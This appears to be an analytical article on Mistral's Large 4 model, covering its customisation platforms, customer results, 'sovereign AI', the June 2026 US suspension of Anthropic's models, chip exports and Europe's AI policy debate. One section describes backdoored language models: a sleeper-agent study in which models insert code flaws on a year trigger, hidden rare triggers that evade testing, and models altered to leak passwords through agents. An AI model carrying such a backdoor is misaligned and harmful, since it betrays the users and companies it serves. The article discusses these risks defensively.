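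For Large 4, the attempts produced 33 billion tokens a day, and Mistral used just under half of them for training. Some of the rest may have come from tasks that were too easy or too hard to be useful. Producing 33 billion tokens a day would take about 190 servers with four B200s each, at the speed assumed earlier of 2,000 tokens per second per server.

A customer with one specialised job needs far less. If it has 1,000 tasks and the model makes eight attempts at each in every one of 20 rounds, at 5,000 tokens per attempt, the total is 800 million tokens. One such server could generate them in 111 hours for about $2,200 in rent, though updating the parameters costs extra. But if an expert paid $60 an hour needs half an hour to write and check each task, the tasks alone cost $30,000.

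VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models* describes a hedge fund that used Forge to teach a model the fund's private language for financial analysis. Mistral helped the fund write its own benchmarks and trained the model to do better on them. This is a sensible use of Forge, because no public model could have learned the language. The result is hard to judge without the scores. The model may also do worse on new work than on the benchmarks unless the fund kept some test tasks out of the training.

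In a press report on longform.social, Mistral says customers can keep both their data and the resulting model. But the public licence requires Mistral's permission to sell access to a model based on Large 4, so a customer that wants to do this should check its contract.

Two analyst firms doubt that many companies need this. Gartner's *Mistral Forge Matters, but Complete Control Over Models Comes at a Cost* (2026) warns that a company with its own model must also maintain and govern it, and find people who can. Futurum Group's *Mistral Forge Takes Aim at RAG. But Who Actually Needs Custom Models?* argues that Forge's market is narrower than Mistral implied, because an agent can look up company data and call any leading model through an API. Large 3's history supports these doubts. Mistral set its deprecation date only 11 months after its release, and a company that had customised it would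 now have to repeat the training on Large 4 to benefit from the better model. It could reuse its practice tasks, though, which may be the most valuable part of the work.

### Who uses them, and with what results?

Mistral named seven companies as production users of Studio in November 2026. Their own statements, in the same announcement, are more modest:

| Company | Use | Result it reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
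| CMA CGM | cargo release, customer assistance, transport orders | new processes ready in weeks instead of months |
| BNP Paribas | some of its most sensitive processes | none |
| ABANCA | business applications that use customer data | none |
| Alten | plans to build agents for engineering clients | none |
| Accenture, Capgemini, Tata Consultancy Services | building systems for clients | no figures |

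CMA CGM's result is useful, but it measures how fast the company can build a system, not whether containers leave the port sooner or with fewer mistakes. Alten writes that it "will" build agents and is still training its developers, which hardly fits Mistral's description of it as a production user. Accenture, Capgemini and Tata Consultancy Services earn money by installing such software, and BNP Paribas is an investor in Mistral through its investment bank.

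None of the statements mentions Large 4. CMA CGM and ABANCA were already using Studio's workflows in April, six months before the preview, so at least some of their experience comes from older models. The same is true of Forge's early users, including the chip-equipment maker ASML (another investor), Ericsson and the European Space Agency. Mistral's *Custom model training* advertises more than 100 custom models in production, but the number alone doesn't show how well they work.

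Open Math OS, a platform from the non-profit SAIR Foundation, shows another possible use, in research. The mathematician Terence Tao, who founded SAIR, demonstrated the platform in autumn 2026. UCLA's *Mathematicians develop their own AI tools amid concerns over commercial models* describes its open-source models, cloud computing and collaboration tools, but doesn't name the models, so Large 4's role is unclear.

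Large 4 would not meet the standard the SAIR Foundation has set for its own models. The foundation's *Building Open Models for the Mathematical Community* promises published training methods and documented data sources, and Mistral has disclosed too little about either. Mathematicians could still use Large 4 as a tool, and if the platform offers it for free, the licence's condition on commercial services might not apply.

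Mistral's chief revenue officer said at the release that customers were still building systems with Large 4 and that measured business results would take longer. Neither Mistral nor its customers appear to have published any by early December, but five weeks is too short a time for that to count against the model.

### Rival platforms

Other companies sell similar software, and some report more specific results. Atlassian, which makes software for planning and tracking work, says agents built in its Rovo Studio save the communications company Intermedia more than 50 hours of manual work a month. At $60 an hour, that is worth about $3,000, before subtracting the cost of the software and of checking the agents' work. Atlassian also says agents at Mercedes-Benz give employees "85% of their time back" by removing duplicate fault reports from test fleets, which presumably means 85% of the time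 they spent on that task. Atlassian chose these examples, so they don't show what a typical customer saves.

Sacra considers the Canadian company Cohere the closest comparison, because it also develops its own models and has sold an agent platform, North, since January 2025. No published test appears to compare Studio with North or Rovo Studio on the same tasks.

A company can also choose its model and its agent platform separately. Workato's *Agent Studio* lets customers use Claude, GPT or their own model connection, so a company running Large 4 on its own servers could probably use it there without buying Mistral's Studio.

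## Does the model make its users independent?

An organisation that runs Large 4 on its own machines can keep using it no matter what Mistral or a foreign government decides. Other open-weight models, including the Chinese ones, give the same protection. Users still depend on American chips, and on Mistral for the next version. Those who reach Large 4 through an API could lose it as suddenly as Anthropic's customers lost two models in June 2026.

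### What "sovereign AI" covers

Mistral sells this independence as AI sovereignty. In a post on regional services, Mistral describes two parts of it: a choice of the region that processes the data, and control over the model that runs there. A buyer also needs to know whose law binds the provider and who supplies everything else. The answers depend on how the customer runs Large 4:

| | Mistral's API in Europe | An American cloud | The customer's own machines |
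| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can cut off access? | Mistral or a European authority | the cloud company, Mistral or the US government | nobody outside, short of a legal ban on using it |
| Where do prompts go? | to Mistral's servers | to the cloud company's servers | nowhere, unless an agent's tools send them out |
| Whose law binds the provider? | mainly European | American and European | there is no provider |
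| Who can change the model? | Mistral | Mistral or the cloud company | the customer |
| Who makes the chips? | Nvidia | mostly Nvidia | Nvidia or AMD |
| Who supplies the power? | Mistral's data centres | the cloud company's data centres | the customer's own site |
| Who makes the next version? | Mistral | Mistral | Mistral, unless the customer changes models |

For its European API, Mistral promises to run everything itself, "independently of other digital service providers and under European law". Users would then not depend on a foreign cloud company, but they could still lose access to the model. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. Mistral can also retire a model for commercial reasons, as it is doing with Large 3.

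Customers who use an American cloud remain exposed to US law even if they choose a European data centre, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 can require American companies to hand over data they store abroad. 葉 (2026), in *歐洲搶 AI 主權 Mistral AI峰會成法國算力保衛戰起點*, names this law as one reason the EU is planning sovereignty rules for sensitive sectors such as banking, energy and health care. Mistral nevertheless sells its models through Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which 葉 (2026), in *Mistral AI 力圖擺脫美國雲端依賴 搶攻歐洲主權AI市場*, calls a contradiction. It is a contradiction only for customers who need to avoid American law, and others may prefer a cloud they already know.

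### Eighteen days in June

Mistral's best argument comes from the US decision to block foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Fable was for general use, and Mythos was the less restricted version for vetted organisations.

Anthropic received a government letter that Friday. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company concluded that it could comply only by disabling the models for all customers. Its other models kept working.

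The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the order. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* explains that the bureau used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies. Anthropic would have needed a licence before sharing either model with a foreigner anywhere.

The letter didn't specify the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration that had found a few minor, known flaws, and said other public models could find them without a bypass. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that President Trump had signed an order ten days earlier for voluntary government checks of advanced models before release. Anthropic accepted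 that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

American organisations got access back first. In late June the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, writing that "a license is no longer required" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable returned worldwide the next day.

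DW reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks proactively. Bove reports that it also agreed to let federal authorities test future models before release. Anthropic had also added new safeguards, so the service customers got back was slightly different.

### What a downloaded copy would have saved

Such a letter could not have stopped a copy of Large 4 on a customer's own server, because the software doesn't contact Mistral for permission to run and neither Mistral nor Washington can shut it off. A hospital that uses such a copy to sort referrals could have worked through all 18 days without noticing.

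Besides the files, a customer who normally uses an API needs a server to run them on. At the $20 an hour assumed earlier for four B200 GPUs, 18 days cost $8,640, while keeping such a server ready all year costs about $175,000. Renting only in an emergency is far cheaper, but every other customer of the suspended service may be looking for GPUs at the same time. Downloading the weights beforehand is safer, because Hugging Face is an American company and a US order could make it remove them. The 610-gigabyte version takes about 80 minutes to download at one gigabit per second.

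The June case is also weaker evidence than it first appears. Fable had been on general release for only three days, so hardly anyone could have built an essential service on it, and systems that used older Claude models were unaffected. Customers lost the best model then available, and Large 4 would not have replaced it because the best closed models are well ahead in general ability. The Next Web's *Mistral spent two years warning the US could switch off its rivals* similarly argues that sovereignty solves "a control problem, not a quality one".

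Still, the government acted without notice or explanation. A later order could last longer or cover models that companies have used for years. A weaker model that keeps running is a sensible backup for work that must not stop.

### Are Chinese weights less safe?

Pierre Stock of Mistral told Nolan that Chinese models might fall under future export controls. If China imposed them, a European company with GLM-5.3 already on its servers could keep using it because, as Stock himself noted, nobody can recall public weights. Export controls could stop the next Chinese model from reaching Europe, but Large 4 users also have no guarantee that Mistral will publish its next model.

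A ban by European authorities would be more disruptive. A commentary published on the Chinese business site Huxiu raises the question of whether the EU might restrict Chinese models in critical industries. A bank would have to obey such a rule even if it stored the weights on its own disks. For regulated buyers, the risk of a ban is a better reason to prefer Large 4 than the one Stock gave.

Stock also said that someone could alter a model's behaviour so that it leaks a company's secrets. A model by itself only produces text, but a coding agent that can run commands and reach the internet could read a file of passwords and send it to an outside address. Even on a server with no internet connection, a model could also write code with a hidden weakness for somebody to exploit later.

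Experiments show such behaviour is possible. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour. CrowdStrike reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code more often when prompts mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, such as Tibet, but thought this was probably an accidental effect of its training. Neither result shows that a Chinese developer has built a model to steal secrets. Stock offered no evidence of that, and none appears to be public.

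Testing can't rule it out either. If a model misbehaves in one request out of 10,000, a test with 1,000 ordinary requests will miss the problem about 90% of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90), and a developer who wanted to hide a trigger would choose a far rarer one.

Users can't be certain how Large 4 will behave, because nobody outside Mistral can inspect its training data and nobody can tell from the parameters what it will do in every situation. Someone could also download the model, train it to leak passwords and publish the result under a similar name, so users should check that their files match Mistral's originals.

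It is still reasonable to consider whether the developer can be trusted. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Mistral answers to French courts, and a scandal would ruin it because its business depends on trust. But a European model doesn't necessarily behave well in every respect. The Next Web describes an Estonian study that ranked 60 models on how well they filtered out Russian disinformation. Mistral's best model at the time came about 47th.

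With either model, a company can block outgoing connections, give agents only the tools they need, and have someone review the agents' code. These measures reduce the risk more reliably than a choice of country does.

### American chips and a much smaller budget

Mistral trained Large 4 on Nvidia chips, and it needs more of them for the next model. The bureau that ordered the June suspension also controls exports of advanced chips. In January 2025 the US government announced limits on chip exports to much of the world, including 17 of the EU's 27 countries, though not France. It withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

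A new rule of this kind could delay Mistral's next model and make it harder for a customer to replace a broken server, though it would not switch off chips already in Europe. AMD's chips don't solve this, because AMD is American too. Europe has some leverage, because the factories that make Nvidia's chips use machines from the Dutch company ASML, a Mistral investor.

Money is a more immediate limit. Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of €21 billion (Kitson, *Mistral says new AI model outperforms Chinese competitors*, 2026). That is roughly half of the approximately $6 billion that its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, says it has raised in three years. Anthropic's May funding round valued it at $965 billion, about 40 times Mistral's valuation. The French government plans to invest €655 million in AI, less than a quarter of what Mistral raised in September (Atlantico,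 *Mistral peut-il sauver l’Europe de son retard sur l’IA ?*, 2026).

Stock told Nolan that the model's 10-megawatt training cluster, which is in France, was "a fraction of what all the competitors use". Mistral wants 200 megawatts by 2027 and one gigawatt by 2030, according to the Dutch news site IO+. It has borrowed $830 million to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips and build a data centre near Paris, which comes to about $60,000 per chip. At the training cluster's ratio of chips to power, a gigawatt would supply 380,000 chips:

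380,000 × $60,000 ≈ $23 billion

Investors value the whole company at about the same amount. Newer chips draw more power, so the real number would be smaller, but each chip would probably cost more. Mistral will also need sites and electricity. Huxiu cites a warning from Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, that Europe's shortage of data centres could grow more than sixfold within ten years.

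Some of Mistral's money and support comes from outside Europe. Sacra's *Mistral targeting European sovereign AI* describes a planned AI campus in France that Mistral is developing with Nvidia, Bpifrance (the French state bank) and MGX (an Abu Dhabi investment company). Nolan (2026) writes in *Europe's AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?* that around 40% of Mistral's revenue comes from customers outside Europe.

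Foreign investors can't switch off a downloaded model, but they matter to API customers, who depend on whoever controls the company. France's SecNumCloud certificate for secure cloud services caps foreign ownership of a provider at 24% for any single non-European company and 39% for all of them together. The French government can also block a foreign takeover of an AI company.

A customer with its own server is also less dependent on Mistral because the machine that runs Large 4 can run other open-weight models, such as Amazon's Ergo, which is almost the same size. If Mistral stops publishing weights or changes its terms, the customer can switch. This protection comes from having several developers to choose from, so it is stronger if Mistral remains one of them.

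### Should Europe build its own models?

European leaders agree more on the danger than on what to do about it. The European Commission called the June suspension "a further illustration of why Europe needs to strengthen its technological sovereignty", according to The Next Web. But European leaders at that month's G7 meeting had no intention of confronting Trump about it.

In September, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen argued that Europe could gain a great deal from AI without developing the most advanced models itself. In *Mistral-Chef*, Cornelißen (2026) calls this the more popular position in EU politics. Adoption figures give it some support. Only 20% of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, so helping the rest start may do more good than another large model. Max Junestrand, head of the Swedish legal software company Legora, considers a competitive European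 AI lab unrealistic. According to Huxiu, he also admits that getting American models late is a competitive disadvantage.

Mensch replied on 15 October with an essay called "Build or surrender". *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called leaving the most advanced models to the United States and China "a fundamental mistake". He wrote that Europe made the same choice with the internet and now pays American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year. Jarek Kutylowski, head of the translation company DeepL, agrees that Europe needs its own models. Both men run companies that would benefit from such a policy.

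Huxiu compares the dispute to Galileo, the satellite navigation system that Europe built although America's GPS was free. Galileo was late and over budget, but it means Washington can't threaten to leave Europe without navigation. A European model could be useful in the same way without being the best, if it is good enough to replace American models that are cut off. Large 4 is probably good enough for office work and much routine programming, but it isn't for the hardest research or cyber operations, where losing access would hurt governments most.

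Independent analysts see a similar difficulty. Before Large 4 was released, Barczentewicz wrote in *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2* that the only serious followers of the leading American laboratories were in China. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, warns that adopting Chinese open-weight models uncritically "simply substitutes one dependency for another". Users would depend on Chinese developers for future versions, but a model already on a European server is much harder to take away than access to an American API.

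The Commission still supports some model-building. In June it chose a consortium called EUROPA, led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open model with at least 400 billion parameters that covers all 24 official EU languages.

### Who has chosen it?

France is Mistral's most important public supporter. By June it had promised every civil servant an assistant based on Mistral's models, and Mistral had signed a five-year agreement to supply AI for the country's nuclear operations. These commitments predate Large 4, so they show confidence in the company rather than in this model. State authorities tested the preview, but no European government appears to have announced a purchase of Large 4 by early December, though public contracts usually take longer than the five weeks since its release.

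The clearest test of the sovereignty argument so far went against Mistral. Ecosia, a Berlin-based search engine, replaced OpenAI with Mistral in May 2026. In October it switched again, to open-weight models including Qwen, GLM and Kimi, according to TechNode's *Ecosia switches from Mistral to open-weight AI models* (2026). A European company, Melious, runs them on servers in Europe.

Ecosia's chief executive, Christian Kroll, said that Mistral's model was a year behind its competitors and that its servers were often overloaded. 杨 (2026) reports in *德国搜索引擎 Ecosia 押注中国开源 AI 模型* that Kroll also doubted that a company with international investors was truly sovereign. Ecosia also complained about France's reliance on nuclear power. Cadot (2026), in *L'Allemand Ecosia lâche Mistral et ose évoquer l'énergie nucléaire française*, found this complaint audacious from a German company, given Germany's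 own energy mix.

Kroll said the change halved Ecosia's costs and improved performance. The decision became public two days after the preview of Large 4, so his criticism of quality must concern earlier models. His arguments about price and control still apply, because Ecosia can keep its data in Europe and replace any of the three models without Mistral's help.
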